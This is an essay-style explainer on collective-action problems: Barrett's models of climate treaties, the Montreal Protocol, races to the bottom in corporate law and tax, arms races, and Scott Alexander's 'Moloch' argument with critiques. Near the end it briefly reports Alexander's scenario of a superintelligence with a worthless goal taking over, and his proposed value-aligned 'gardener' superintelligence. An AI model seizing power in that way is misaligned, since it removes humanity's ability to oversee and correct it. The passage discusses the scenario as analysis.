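A global sink has few of these advantages. No country can exclude another from the atmosphere, so the group has no boundary to defend. About 200 states share it, with very different incomes and exposures to harm, and no government above them backs up their rules. Joining a treaty is voluntary, and members can leave. Much of the damage comes decades after the emissions and falls on people who had no say in them. *Governing the Invisible Commons* observes that research on commons has dealt mostly with small groups taking things out of a resource, then applies the same theory to ozone depletion.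 But states have solved the ozone problem much better than the climate problem, so the size of the sink cannot fully explain why cooperation fails.

### What treaties can and cannot enforce

In *The Paris Agreement* (2016), the economist Scott Barrett criticizes negotiators for repeatedly treating climate change as a prisoner's dilemma and then relying on voluntary contributions. He says the international system is very bad at enforcement and very good at coordination, so treaties should ask states to coordinate.

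He supports this with a family of simple models in a 2016 article, *Coordination vs. voluntarism and enforcement in sustaining international environmental cooperation*. Lecture slides from Ruhr University Bochum (2021) set out the models step by step. Each of N countries chooses whether to cut its pollution. A cut costs the country 1 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of b, which is less than 1, so no country cuts alone, though all would gain if all did. Each country also chooses whether to join a treaty whose members act together for their common good.

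In this model, a voluntary treaty is either small or not worth much. Its members gain from making cuts only if there are more than 1/b of them. Suppose there are 100 countries and b is 0.3, so that four members are enough. If one of the four left, the cuts would end and it would lose its gain of 0.2. A fifth country would get 0.5 by joining but 1.2 by staying out, so the treaty stops at four members and achieves 4 per cent of the gain from full cooperation. If b is only 0.02, 51 countries join and the treaty achieves about half the possible gain, but that gain is small because cuts bring little net benefit even when everyone makes them.

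In Barrett's simplified model, smallpox eradication is a different kind of game, called an assurance game. Eliminating the disease is each country's best choice if the others eliminate it too, and a poor choice if they don't. A country that eliminated smallpox while it survived elsewhere still had to vaccinate against its return. Once the disease was gone everywhere, all countries could stop paying for a costly and somewhat risky vaccine.

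### Known and unknown thresholds

Some environmental damage comes suddenly, as when a fishery collapses or an ice sheet passes the point of no return. Barrett (2013) found that if countries know exactly where the threshold for such damage is, and avoiding it is worth much more than it costs, a treaty can easily coordinate them to stay short of it. The threat of catastrophe deters them from crossing the threshold, even though the treaty has no penalty of its own. This result holds when countries are uncertain how bad the catastrophe would be, but it normally fails when they are uncertain where the threshold is.

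Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested the prediction on 500 students in groups of ten. Each student could buy ten cheap poker chips at €0.10 and ten expensive ones at €1, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, every member lost €15. The threshold averaged 150 chips in all groups, or 15 per student, so cheap chips alone could not reach that average. Some groups knew the threshold was exactly 150. The others knew only that it lay in a range, with every value equally likely. Before buying, students proposed a group target and made non-binding pledges.

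A student who holds back one expensive chip saves €1 and loses the €0.05 it would have paid, a net gain of €0.95. If the group aims for the top of a range that is R chips wide, the missing chip raises the chance of catastrophe by 1/R, for an expected loss of €15/R. Holding back is therefore profitable when R is above 15/0.95, or about 15.8. The expected loss is €1.50 with a range of 145 to 155, which makes the game an assurance game, and €0.75 with a range of 140 to 160, which makes it a prisoner's dilemma.

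| Threshold | Predicted game | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Students who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | assurance | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | assurance | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | prisoner's dilemma | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | prisoner's dilemma | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | prisoner's dilemma | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145 to 155 version each had at least a 30 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe. In the three versions with wider ranges, 29 of the 30 groups had no chance, and the remaining group reduced the probability of catastrophe by 7 per cent. But even with the widest range, players would have kept more money by cooperating. Each started with €31 and would have gone home with €30 if everyone had bought all 20 chips, compared with €16 if nobody had bought any.

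The dividing line depends on how large the loss is relative to the cost of the last bit of effort, so no fixed percentage can be carried over to the climate. If the catastrophe had cost each player €30, the line would have been at about 31.6 chips, and the two middle ranges would have fallen on the safe side of it. Knowing the threshold doesn't guarantee success, because everyone contributing nothing is still an equilibrium, and two of the ten groups that knew the threshold missed it.

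Barrett and Dannenberg's students played for real only once, while states meet repeatedly and can see what the others have done. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, put 240 people in groups of six, gave each person $40 and let them contribute up to $4 a round for ten rounds. If a group's total contributions fell short of a threshold, its members lost 90 per cent of their remaining money. Groups had on average a 90 per cent chance of avoiding the loss when they knew the threshold was $120, but only a 42 per cent chance when it could be anything from $0 to $240.

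Uncertainty did less harm here than in the single round. Groups that stayed uncertain about the threshold contributed $101 on average, although the researchers' simplified model of self-interested players predicted about $11. Other groups began with the same uncertainty and got a surprise warning halfway through. Learning that the threshold was between $84 and $156 did not help, but learning that it was between $108 and $132 raised contributions significantly in the second half and brought the chance of success to 61 per cent. With only ten groups per version, the improvement in the success rate could be chance. Only two of those ten groups reached the $132 needed to be safe, which would have cost each player $22 in total. Most aimed for the middle of the range and accepted roughly even odds of disaster.

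### Ozone and climate

In 1987, 24 countries negotiated the Montreal Protocol to reduce the production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that damage the ozone layer. According to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*, developed countries phased out CFCs by 1995 and the rest of the world did so by 2010, and every United Nations member eventually ratified the treaty. *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025) describes the ozone layer as the only planetary system that people have endangered and then begun to restore.

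The treaty restricted trade in the controlled substances between members and non-members, rather than relying on a known threshold. In the earlier model with 100 countries and a b of 0.02, suppose trade with each other country is worth 0.05. A member loses its trade with every outsider, and an outsider loses its trade with every member. The first country to join loses its trade with all the others, but once 60 others are in, a country does better by joining. Both "nobody joins" and "everybody joins" are equilibria, so the ban has turned a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. If everybody joins, no trade is lost. But if trade with each partner were worth less than about 0.01, the threat would be too small, and even the last country would do better by staying out.

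The ban also stopped producers from moving to a non-member country and selling back to member countries. India joined in 1992 under pressure from the trade restrictions and with a promise of payments, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*.

The ozone treaty succeeded partly because it was well designed and partly because ozone was the easier problem. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* lists strong scientific agreement, a danger that was easy to explain (skin cancer) and reasonable substitutes for CFCs. For most countries the benefits of acting exceeded the costs, and some influential states had reason to act even if no one else did, so they were never in a prisoner's dilemma.

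The climate agreements had neither the trade threat nor these advantages. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emission limits for developed countries, but the United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew without penalty. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argued that tighter limits would not help unless a treaty enforced both participation and compliance. The Paris Agreement of 2015 dropped binding targets in favor of "pledge and review", in which each state decides what to offer and others examine the offer. Keohane and Oppenheimer (2016), in *Paris*, say negotiators reached this agreement by accepting vague obligations. Barrett reports a laboratory test of the same procedure in which review raised the groups' targets, and indirectly their pledges, but not what people contributed.

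Barrett says the Montreal Protocol, by limiting CFCs, which also warm the planet, has reduced greenhouse gas emissions four to five times as much as the Kyoto Protocol tried and failed to cut them. He would like more treaties of this kind alongside the Paris Agreement, each covering one gas or industry in which countries gain by doing what the others do. His examples include technical standards for aircraft, shipping and electric cars.

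A trade threat against all greenhouse gases would be harder to make credible. Nearly everything that countries trade involves some emissions, so a serious restriction would also hurt the countries imposing it. Barrett warned in 2008 that strong restrictions might be neither credible nor legitimate. Even a credible threat would not guarantee cooperation. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) conclude in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* that linking trade to climate policy produces, at best, a coordination game, in which countries could still get stuck in the worse equilibrium.

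## Races to the bottom

In a race to the bottom, rivals lower a standard step by step because whoever has the lower standard takes business or position from the others. The competition itself causes the damage, whereas users of a commons can ruin it without competing for anything.

The idea comes from American company law. A company in the United States can take its charter from any state, wherever it does business. That state collects fees from the company and sets the rules between its managers and shareholders. Justice Louis Brandeis explained how companies had grown so large in his dissent in *Liggett v. Lee*, a 1933 U.S. Supreme Court case about a Florida tax on chain stores. States had once limited a company's size. New York, for example, allowed business corporations no more than $2 million in capital until 1881. Brandeis argued that the leading industrial states gave up such limits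 because companies could escape them by taking a charter from smaller states that wanted the fees.

New York loosened its corporate law in 1890, after companies had begun to leave for New Jersey. Two years later its governor approved a special charter for General Electric, modelled on New Jersey's law, because the company would otherwise have incorporated there. Even so, 1,336 companies took New Jersey charters in the first seven months of 1899. Brandeis called this a race "not of diligence, but of laxity", although people often credit him with the phrase "race to the bottom". New Jersey tightened its rules in 1913, under Governor Woodrow Wilson, and lost the business to Delaware, which had copied the older, looser law.

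In 1974 William Cary, a law professor and former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, made the same charge against Delaware. Loewenstein (2000) reports in *Delaware as Demon* that Cary counted 606 Delaware companies among the 1,505 on the New York Stock Exchange and noted that company fees brought in about a quarter of the state's revenue. Managers decide where to incorporate, so Cary thought Delaware's legislature and courts favoured managers over shareholders and would match any state that offered managers more. He wanted the federal government to set minimum protections for shareholders.

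### How the undercutting works

A race to the bottom needs a prize that can move between rivals, such as a charter, a factory or a contract, and a standard that is burdensome to keep. One rival lowers its standard and takes the prize. Another goes lower to win it back, and the first responds by going lower still. This continues until the standard can't fall any further, and the rivals then share the prize as they did at the start.

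Suppose two builders, A and B, compete every year for a contract worth 100, and each spends 20 a year on safety. The client prefers the builder who spends less on safety, because that builder can finish sooner, and splits the work equally if they spend the same. A builder who did the whole job with no safety spending would expect to lose 60 to accidents. Every 1 spent on safety reduces that loss by 3, so spending 20 eliminates it. A builder who does half the job has half the losses. A builder without a rival would therefore spend the full 20.

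| | A's safety spending | B's safety spending | A's share of the contract | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 20 | half | 30 | 30 |
| A cuts | 19 | 20 | all | 78 | −20 |
| B cuts | 19 | 18 | none | −19 | 76 |
| A cuts again | 17 | 18 | all | 74 | −18 |
| After 20 cuts | 1 | 0 | none | −1 | 40 |
| A matches B | 0 | 0 | half | 20 | 20 |

Each cut raised the profit of the builder who made it. A's first cut took its profit from 30 to 78, and B's response turned a loss of 20 into a profit of 76. At the end, each builder again has half the contract but earns 20 instead of 30. Neither can start spending on safety again alone, because a builder who spent even 1 on it would lose all the work.

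Kirsten Engel, a law professor, notes that scholars have traditionally based the idea of a race to the bottom on models such as the prisoner's dilemma. The example fits that model if the builders can choose only between spending 20 and spending nothing. A builder then gets 40 if it alone cuts, 30 if neither cuts, 20 if both cut and −20 if only the other cuts. If they can also choose any level in between, neither has a dominant strategy, because each does best by spending just less than the other. If the law held B to 20 and left A free, A would stop at 19, so safety falls to zero only because each builder keeps responding to the other's cuts.

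An enforced minimum of 20 for both builders would bring their profits back to 30, and neither would lose business. If the minimum bound only one of them, the other would win the whole contract.

### Rivals and polluters

A's first cut takes half the contract from B, whereas a fish farmer who switches off his filter takes no customers from anyone. We can tell the two cases apart by asking whether the party would still lower its standard if it had no rivals, as the fish farmer would but the builder would not.

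Two builders are enough for a race to the bottom, whereas a lake can absorb the waste of a few farms. Restraint also leads to a greater loss in a race. A builder who is alone in keeping up its safety spending gets no work, but a captain who leaves some fish in the sea still brings home a catch.

Many real cases combine the two problems, because a standard often protects outsiders as well. Suppose passers-by suffered the accident losses instead of the builders. Each builder would go from 30 to 50, and the passers-by would lose 60. The builders would then have no reason to want a rule. They would also have cut safety spending even without a rival, since it brought them no benefit.

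Revesz (1997) stresses this distinction for American states in *The Race to the Bottom and Federal Environmental Regulation*. A state might relax its pollution rules to attract factories, or it might let its factories' smoke drift over the border, and the two problems call for different remedies. The Clean Air Act of 1970 led to national limits on pollutants in the surrounding air. States could meet these limits by encouraging factories to build tall chimneys, which carried the smoke to other states. The country had two chimneys higher than 500 feet in 1970 and more than 180 by 1985. This could happen without states undercutting one another. A limit on pollution that crosses state lines would have addressed the problem more directly than a national standard for the air within each state.

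### Hockey helmets and positional competition

The economist Thomas Schelling opened a 1973 article with professional ice hockey players, most of whom played without helmets although they knew the danger. Robert Frank, another economist, explains this as a contest for small advantages. A player without a helmet sees and hears slightly better than an opponent wearing one. Once every player goes without, they all face the risk with no advantage over each other, so they may vote to require helmets even though none of them would wear one while the others didn't. The National Hockey League made helmets compulsory for new players in 1979.

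Schelling's own evidence leaves some doubt about which game the players were in. One player said that he went without a helmet because the others did. If he meant that he would have looked timid in a helmet, but would have worn one if the others had, this was an assurance game, and a joint decision could have held without penalties. If he meant that he needed the better view, it was a race. A compulsory rule works in both cases, which is one reason its success doesn't show which game they were in.

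Frank calls the wider pattern *positional competition*, competition for things whose value depends on how much one has compared with others. In his example, a parent who wants to live near a good school can take a riskier job for higher pay and use the money to outbid other families for a house. If all the parents do this, they push up house prices, and half of the children still go to schools in the bottom half. Frank argues that workplace safety rules can help even workers who know the risks and freely accept them, because the rules stop workers from trading safety for an advantage that disappears when others do the same.

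The argument depends on how much people care about rank, which varies from one good to another. In a 1998 study, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked people whether they would prefer an income of $50,000 in a society where others earned $25,000, or $100,000 where others earned $200,000. About half chose the lower income. Respondents cared much less about rank when asked about holidays. The choices were hypothetical, so the difference between income and holidays matters more than the exact share.

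### Arms races

In an arms race, rivals drive spending up. The builders' example becomes an arms race if the client gives the contract to whoever spends more. Starting from 20 each, A goes to 21, B to 22, and so on. When both spend 50 they make no profit, yet either would gain 49 by going to 51. As in a race to the bottom, equal moves leave the shares unchanged. But in an arms race the rivals waste their own resources, whereas in a race to the bottom they give up a protection, and the people who lose it may not be the rivals themselves.

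Whether an arms race levels off depends on how strongly each side reacts to the other's spending. Between the world wars, the English physicist Lewis Fry Richardson modeled this with equations in which a country's spending is pushed up by its rival's arms and held down by the cost of its own. In a simplified version, each of two countries spends 10 plus a fraction k of what the other spent the year before. If k is 0.5, each country's spending settles at 20. If k is 0.9, it settles at 100, and if k is 1 or more, it grows without limit. The equations describe how countries react but not why, so they cannot be used to distinguish a prisoner's dilemma from deadlock.

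### The argument that competition improves standards

Ralph Winter, a law professor who later became a federal judge, replied to Cary in 1977 that competition between states should produce better company law. As Loewenstein explains the reasoning, investors will pay less for shares in a company if they think its state's law leaves them unprotected. The company then pays more for capital than its competitors and earns less, so its share price falls. Somebody can buy it cheaply, move it to a state with better law and profit from the rise in value. Managers who fear such a takeover will choose a state whose law investors like.

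For example, if a lax law lets managers take 5% of a company's value, informed investors will pay only 95% of that value for it. A founder who sells the company's shares for the first time bears that loss. Kahan (2023), in *The State of State Competition for Incorporations Revisited*, thinks this part of the argument is fairly strong. It is weaker for companies that have already sold their shares, because managers who dominate the board can block a move that would help shareholders, and may gain more from keeping their jobs than they lose on their own shares.

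Richard Revesz extended the defence of competition to environmental rules in 1992. He argues that states competing for factories are selling the right to locate there, and that people usually think competition among sellers is good. He relies on a model by the economists Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab, in which many places compete for capital through taxes and environmental standards. Each place tightens its standard until the benefit of slightly cleaner air equals the wages residents lose. Suppose a stricter rule is worth $3 million a year to a town but would drive away a factory and cost residents $2 million a year in wages. The town adopts the rule because it is better off without the factory.

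The model works because the same people breathe the air and earn the wages, and because their government acts for them. It also assumes that no firm or state is powerful enough to dictate terms. Revesz accepts that competition can make rules too lax if a firm has such power, but he points out that a powerful state can make them too strict. He also argues that a national environmental standard wouldn't end a harmful race, because states would compete by cutting other protections or taxes instead. That is a good reason to expect this shift, but it doesn't make the standard useless, since clean water may matter more than whatever the states cut next.

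Engel objected that this optimism had little empirical basis. Swire (1996), in *The Race to Laxity and the Race to Undesirability*, distinguishes whether standards fall from whether people are worse off as a result. The phrase "race to the bottom" combines these questions, but a state with an absurdly strict rule could relax it under competitive pressure and benefit everyone.

The builders and the Oates–Schwab towns reach opposite results mainly because the builders gain much more by winning. A contract is worth far more to the winning builder than it costs to carry out, so the builder will sacrifice a lot to keep it. In the Oates–Schwab model, a little more capital brings a town no net gain, so towns have no reason to fight over it. Real cases fall somewhere between the two, and a government that wants a large factory before an election may be closer to the builders.

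### What happened to company law and corporate tax

The contest for company charters is the original example of a race to the bottom, but a poor one, since few states seem to be competing. Kahan and his colleague Ehud Kamar found that most states would earn little from attracting more companies, because they charged low flat fees or taxed business done in the state regardless of where a company was incorporated. Only Delaware made a serious effort to attract them. Nevada has since found a niche with very lax rules. It raised its maximum annual tax on companies from $85 to $11,100 in 2003 and attracts 6 to 7 per cent of the firms that incorporate outside their home state. Roe (2003) argues in *Delaware's Competition* that Delaware has more to fear from the federal government, which can take over any part of company law, than from other states.

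It is also unclear whether shareholders have lost. Studies of companies that changed states generally find that the share price rises by around 1 per cent on the announcement. Kahan calls this evidence "almost necessarily inconclusive", because shareholders must approve a move and would be expected to reject harmful ones.

Delaware has since faced more pressure. Tesla moved its charter to Texas in 2024, after a Delaware court cancelled Elon Musk's pay package, and other companies threatened to leave. In March 2025 Delaware made it harder for shareholders to challenge deals with a controlling shareholder. That looks like an attempt to keep companies from leaving, though Cary and Winter would still have disagreed about whether investors were worse off.

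Corporate tax offers better evidence of a race. Michael Devereux, Ben Lockwood and Michela Redoano (2008) studied 21 rich countries between 1982 and 1999 and found that a country typically cut its tax rate by about 0.7 percentage points when the others cut theirs by an average of 1 point. According to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, the average rate across the countries it tracks fell from 28 per cent in 2000 to about 21 per cent in 2023.

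The tax race has stayed far from the bottom, however. Governments respond to a 1-point cut by cutting 0.7 points, so each round is smaller than the last, as in Richardson's model with k below 1. Governments also need the revenue, and many companies cannot easily leave their customers and staff. Many governments removed deductions as they cut rates, which helps explain why corporate tax revenue in rich countries has generally held up as a share of the economy. The fall in rates therefore overstates how much revenue governments gave up.

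In 2021 about 130 countries backed a minimum tax of 15 per cent on large multinational companies. If a company pays less than that in one country, other countries can collect the difference, so a country gains little by setting a lower rate. The design can work without every country joining, as long as the countries that matter to companies apply it. President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in January 2025.

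### Labour and environmental rules

Ronald Davies and Krishna Vadlamannati (2013) studied labour standards in 135 countries over 18 years and found that countries tended to weaken their standards when others did. The effect was clearer in enforcement than in the laws themselves, and stronger in countries where standards were already weak. Comparing only statutes would miss much of this, because a government can keep a strict labour code to show voters and trading partners while sending out fewer inspectors.

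Layna Mosley and Saika Uno (2007) found that developing countries that traded more had weaker collective labour rights on average, but those that received more direct foreign investment had stronger ones. A company that has built its own factory is harder to move than a brand that buys shirts from independent suppliers and can switch to a cheaper one within months. The company may also care more about skilled staff. These findings are correlations, and countries with better labour rights may attract more investors.

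The political scientist David Konisky tested whether American states change how much effort they put into environmental regulation in response to the states they compete with for investment. According to the political science site Good Authority, he found that states followed their competitors' increases in effort as well as their cuts. In a race to the bottom, states would follow only the cuts.

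The wider trend doesn't suggest a collapse either. Joseph Shapiro and Reed Walker (2018) found that emissions of the main air pollutants from American manufacturing fell by about 60 per cent between 1990 and 2008, even though output and trade grew. They attribute most of the fall to stricter regulation and little of it to dirty industries moving abroad. This shows that a country can raise its standards while trading more. But much of the regulation was federal, so the finding offers little evidence of what the fifty states would have done on their own.

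### The California effect

In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel named the upward version the "California effect". California limited car exhaust strictly before the rest of the United States did, and federal law let it keep its stricter limits. Carmakers could not give up such a large market, and building one clean version of a model was often cheaper than building a clean one and a dirtier one. Once they had paid to meet the rule, they had less reason to oppose it elsewhere and some reason to want it applied to competitors who had not yet met it. In 1990 Congress brought national limits closer to California's, and other states adopted the Californian rules. Vogel found that German carmakers, who already built cars for California, supported stricter limits in Europe.

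This works because the rule applies to every car sold in California, wherever the factory is. But a carmaker could avoid a California rule on factory wages by moving to Nevada, and still sell its cars to Californians. For the same reason, Vogel's examples are mostly about safe and clean products, while the evidence of undercutting is stronger for taxes and working conditions.

The effect also depends on a government's power to bar products that don't meet its standards. In June 2025 President Trump signed resolutions that cancelled the federal permission for several of California's newest vehicle rules, including one that would have ended sales of new petrol cars by 2035. California sued.

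### When a race goes down, goes up or stops

Standards are most likely to fall when the prize is large and moves easily, and when whoever awards it cannot see the standard or does not care about it. The builders' client looks only at speed. If the client could inspect their safety measures and preferred the safer builder, the same rivalry would push safety spending up. Spending could even rise above 20, the point past which it prevents no further accidents, and the builders would then be in an arms race.

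A race can also stop partway, as it has with corporate tax. In the example, the builder who spends slightly less on safety takes the whole contract. Suppose instead that each 1 of difference in spending moves only a small share of the contract. If that share is 0.5 per cent, neither builder gains by cutting, and both keep spending 20. At 1 per cent they settle between 3 and 4, and at 1.25 per cent or more they spend nothing. A modest change in how clients respond to lower safety spending can therefore determine whether builders keep full protection or drop it entirely.

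Rivals who cannot change how the prize moves between them can still agree on a minimum standard. To hold, the standard must either cover every rival who could take the prize or let the others deny the prize to anyone who goes below it, as the minimum tax tries to do. It must also cover what the rivals actually cut. If countries compete by enforcing their labour laws less strictly, a treaty that only sets out what those laws must say will not stop the race.

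## What Moloch means

The two builders who undercut each other's safety spending both stayed in business, and both would have welcomed a rule that restored the old standard. Suppose instead that a builder who loses a contract goes bankrupt. Soon the only builders left are those who were willing to cut safety, and what the bankrupt ones thought of the cuts no longer matters. Scott Alexander calls this kind of competition Moloch.

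In the Hebrew Bible, Moloch is a god to whom people sacrificed their children. Allen Ginsberg used Moloch as a symbol of the machinery of modern civilisation in his 1955 poem *Howl*, and Language Log traces his use of the name to Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis*. Alexander took the name from Ginsberg for his 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*.

### Who keeps up a system that everyone hates?

The essay starts from a joke in which a man complains to a goddess that people everywhere are hurting each other, although nobody wants to. She replies that in that case they should stop. Alexander thinks they often can't, because each person is responding sensibly to incentives that everyone else creates. Although he doesn't believe in the demon, he finds it useful to imagine the system as a person because this makes it obvious that nobody is in charge of it.

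He illustrates this with an imaginary country that has two rules. Everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must help to kill anybody who breaks a rule, criticises one or fails to enforce one. All the citizens hate the rules, but they obey because they expect the others to enforce them. This is a coordination failure in the narrow sense, because if everyone stopped at the same time, nobody would have a reason to start again.

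José Luis Ricón doubts that such a country would last. In *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a point-by-point reply on his blog Nintil, he imagines somebody telling their family over dinner that the rules are nonsense. The family doesn't kill them, and the agreement spreads from household to household. Spreading agreement this way is the right kind of remedy for a coordination failure, but it relies on nearly perfect trust. If each listener has an independent 1 per cent chance of being an informer, a message that reaches a hundred people has only a 37 per cent chance of reaching no informers.

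### Fourteen examples and several mechanisms

Alexander gives fourteen real or stylised examples of what he calls multipolar traps. Most of them fit a mechanism that has its own name.

| Main mechanism | Alexander's examples |
|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Two players who keep defecting |
| Commons problem | Polluting fish farms; members of Congress who serve their own districts at the country's expense |
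| Race to the bottom | Governments that cut taxes and rules to attract business; sweatshops; politicians who protect subsidies to keep corporate donors |
| Arms race or positional competition | Military spending; dollar auctions; families who take a second job to outbid others for houses near good schools |
| Coordination failure (narrow sense) | Scientists who keep using weak statistics; students and employers who rely on prestigious degrees |
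| Selection | Rats on a crowded island; farming peoples who displaced foragers; cancer |

Some examples could go in more than one row. The sweatshop example involves selection as well as a race, because an owner who raises wages may go bankrupt. The scientists belong with the coordination failures because, in Alexander's description, they would switch to better methods if everyone else did.

In a dollar auction, the highest bidder wins a dollar, but the two highest bidders both pay what they bid. Someone who bid 90 cents and was outbid at 95 loses 90 cents by stopping, but breaks even if a bid of $1 wins. The rival then loses 95 cents by stopping, or only 5 cents if a bid of $1.05 wins. Both can end up paying far more than a dollar, much as two countries in an arms race can spend more than either expected to gain.

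Alexander divides the list differently. He calls the first ten examples races to the bottom, where he says competition is intense enough to destroy everything that doesn't help the competitors. In the last four (education, science, subsidies and Congress), he says something outside the competition, usually social stigma, keeps it in check, so it causes waste rather than ruin.

Ricón, writing on Nintil, objects that this mixes different problems. Nobody in a prisoner's dilemma or a dollar auction has to give up some other value to compete. Corporate subsidies survive partly because companies and their employees want them, so not everyone hates the arrangement. He thinks the word Moloch covers ignorance, irrationality, bad incentives and the limits of human biology. The objection is right, because the examples call for different remedies. A warning may keep people out of a dollar auction, but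 fish farmers who understand their situation perfectly still have a reason to pollute.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, tried to split the concept into three parts in his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). In the first, decision-makers would gain little, or lose, by doing what helps others. In the second, decision-makers can't get reliable information that somebody else has. In the third, a system has faults in several places, so no one party can fix it, even though a joint change could last. Start-up funding can have this third problem. An early investor may reject a promising company because it will need more money later, and other investors may reject it for the same reason. If the company could survive for ten years without their money, their opinions would matter much less.

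Yudkowsky's three categories are more useful than the single name "Moloch" for choosing a remedy, because they separate changing people's rewards, giving them information and getting them to move together. But none of the three requires anyone to be driven out. That kind of selection, which the other mechanisms also lack, is the main thing Alexander's concept adds.

### What selection adds

Alexander imagines rats that arrive on an island with enough food for ten thousand. At first they have time for art. Once the island is full, some of each generation die, and a sect that gives up art to spend more time looking for food loses fewer members. Suppose the sect begins with 1 per cent of the rats, the young adopt their parents' habits, and each member leaves 10 per cent more surviving offspring than an artist does. The sect makes up half the population after about 48 generations and 99 per cent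 after about 96, although no rat has changed its habits.

Now suppose a campaign persuades nine-tenths of the rats to take up art. The remaining food-seekers grow back to half the population after about 23 generations and to 99 per cent after about 71. So the same outcome can return even after nearly all the rats change their minds. In a coordination failure, by contrast, a change of that size would often move everyone to the better equilibrium.

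Selection works like this only if competitors differ, their successors resemble them, and the difference affects who survives or multiplies. Alexander discusses Quiverfull, a Christian movement whose members try to have as many children as possible. If the movement began with 2 per cent of the population and had eight children per couple while everyone else had two, it would be more than half the population in three generations. But according to the movement's own literature, 80 per cent of very religious children leave the church as adults. At that rate, only 1.6 of the eight children would stay to replace their two parents, and the movement would shrink.

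Cancer is one of the clearest examples on the list because it spreads by selection, without any decision. A mutation that makes a cell divide faster leaves more cells with that mutation. Ricón objects to the example because a cell doesn't understand incentives, and a rational cell would not kill the body it lives in. Both points are true, but selection doesn't require cells to understand incentives or act rationally.

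Selection also changes what a remedy has to cover. A fine on both builders can end their race. But if builders enter and leave the market, the fine must also apply to newcomers, including any that start up because the existing builders have agreed to spend more on safety. It also has to last, because a lapse of a few years may be enough for the least careful builders to replace the rest.

### Four things that hold competition back

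Alexander doesn't claim that competition has already destroyed everything people value. He lists four restraints on it.

The first is *excess resources*. When a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, the animals that find it have more food than they can eat, until their population grows to match the supply. He thinks people are living through a similar period of plenty, which leaves room for art and philosophy. The economist Robin Hanson calls this period the "dream time".

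*Physical limits* can make cruelty unprofitable. A slave owner who denies his slaves food and sleep gets less work out of them. Alexander cites the historian John Moes, who noted that owners in the ancient world often paid slaves and let them buy their freedom, and thought the harsher slavery of the American South was probably inefficient. Nintil cites later economic history that found it was efficient. If so, physical limits offer less protection than Alexander suggests, since an owner can profit from treatment far below any decent standard.

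Competition can also reward what people value. A coffee plantation has to please its customers and attract workers. But customers don't protect themselves against a poison they don't know about, and workers lose their bargaining power if five people apply for every job. If a robot can pick the coffee more cheaply, the plantation no longer has to offer workers anything. A rare bird that neither customers nor workers care about never had any protection.

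The last restraint is *coordination*, which Alexander describes as an agreement plus a way of enforcing it. It can come from governments, guilds, religions or groups of students who shun cheats.

He expects technology to weaken all four. Drugs and tracking devices could make it profitable to treat slaves worse. Machines could replace workers, and better propaganda could help politicians win votes without serving voters. If computers could run copies of human minds, the number of minds could grow as fast as the hardware to run them, which would soon use up any surplus resources. Technology also helps people organise, but he thinks this will not be enough. Untraceable markets could make some rules impossible to enforce, and no coalition could restrain a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, if it held most of the world's power.

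He sees two likely endings. A superintelligence with a worthless goal may take over, or copied minds may edit themselves to compete until they have lost everything humans value, possibly including consciousness. His remedy is a "gardener", a single superintelligence that shares human values and is strong enough to stop all competition that threatens those values.

### The argument step by step

The essay is full of poetry and digressions, but its main argument has five premises:

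1. Competition often gives people a chance to gain an advantage by sacrificing something else they value, and they take it.
2. Those who refuse lose out to those who accept, until nothing remains that doesn't help to win.
3. Excess resources, physical limits, the need to please people and coordination have so far slowed this process.
4. Technology will weaken these restraints.
5. Only a single power over all competitors can stop the process permanently.

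Alexander concludes that people should try to build such a power and make sure it shares their values. His critics mostly attack different premises, so one critic can be right without refuting the whole argument.

### Are people too selfish to cooperate?

Ricón objects mainly to the first premise. He says that Alexander seems to assume people are 100 per cent selfish, and that the picture is more hopeful if they are only 95 per cent selfish. People cooperate with friends and relatives, and in experiments even actual prisoners often cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma.

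That small amount of kindness would not save the fish farms by itself. Suppose a farmer counts a dollar lost by someone else as 5 cents of his own. The damage his filter prevents across the lake is then worth about $51 a month to him, but the filter costs $300. He would keep it running only if he counted each dollar his neighbours lost as at least 30 cents or so of his own. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player has to give the other's payoff at least two-thirds of the weight of their own for restraint to be the best choice when the other player also shows restraint.

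Nintil has a better answer for the fish farms. The farmers sign a contract that takes effect only if all of them sign, and a court fines anyone who then switches off a filter. A farmer who expects the rest to sign will make $700 a month if he signs and nothing if he doesn't. One farmer may still refuse unless the others pay him. If he demanded $100 a month from each of them, he would make $100,600 and they would make $600 each, which is still better than nothing. Ricón accepts that a court would have to settle such disputes. Under his solution, the farms don't need a ruler to manage the whole lake, but they still need enforcement, which Alexander included among his restraints.

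Competition can also drive out kind people. If 800 farms run without filters, each makes $200 a month, while a farm with a filter loses $100. The farmers kind enough to keep their filters are then the first to close. Ricón is right that many people care about others, but those people might not survive a long and severe competition.

Evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when successful ones multiply, gives a stronger reason for hope. Kindness can spread if kind people mostly deal with each other. Suppose each player in the same prisoner's dilemma meets someone of their own type with probability r, and otherwise meets a random member of the population. If r is above one half, cooperators earn more than defectors whatever the population mix. If r is below one third, defectors always earn more. Between those values, cooperators earn more only while they are rare enough.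 Friendship, reputation and the right to choose partners all raise r, so selection can favour the kind people Alexander expects it to remove.

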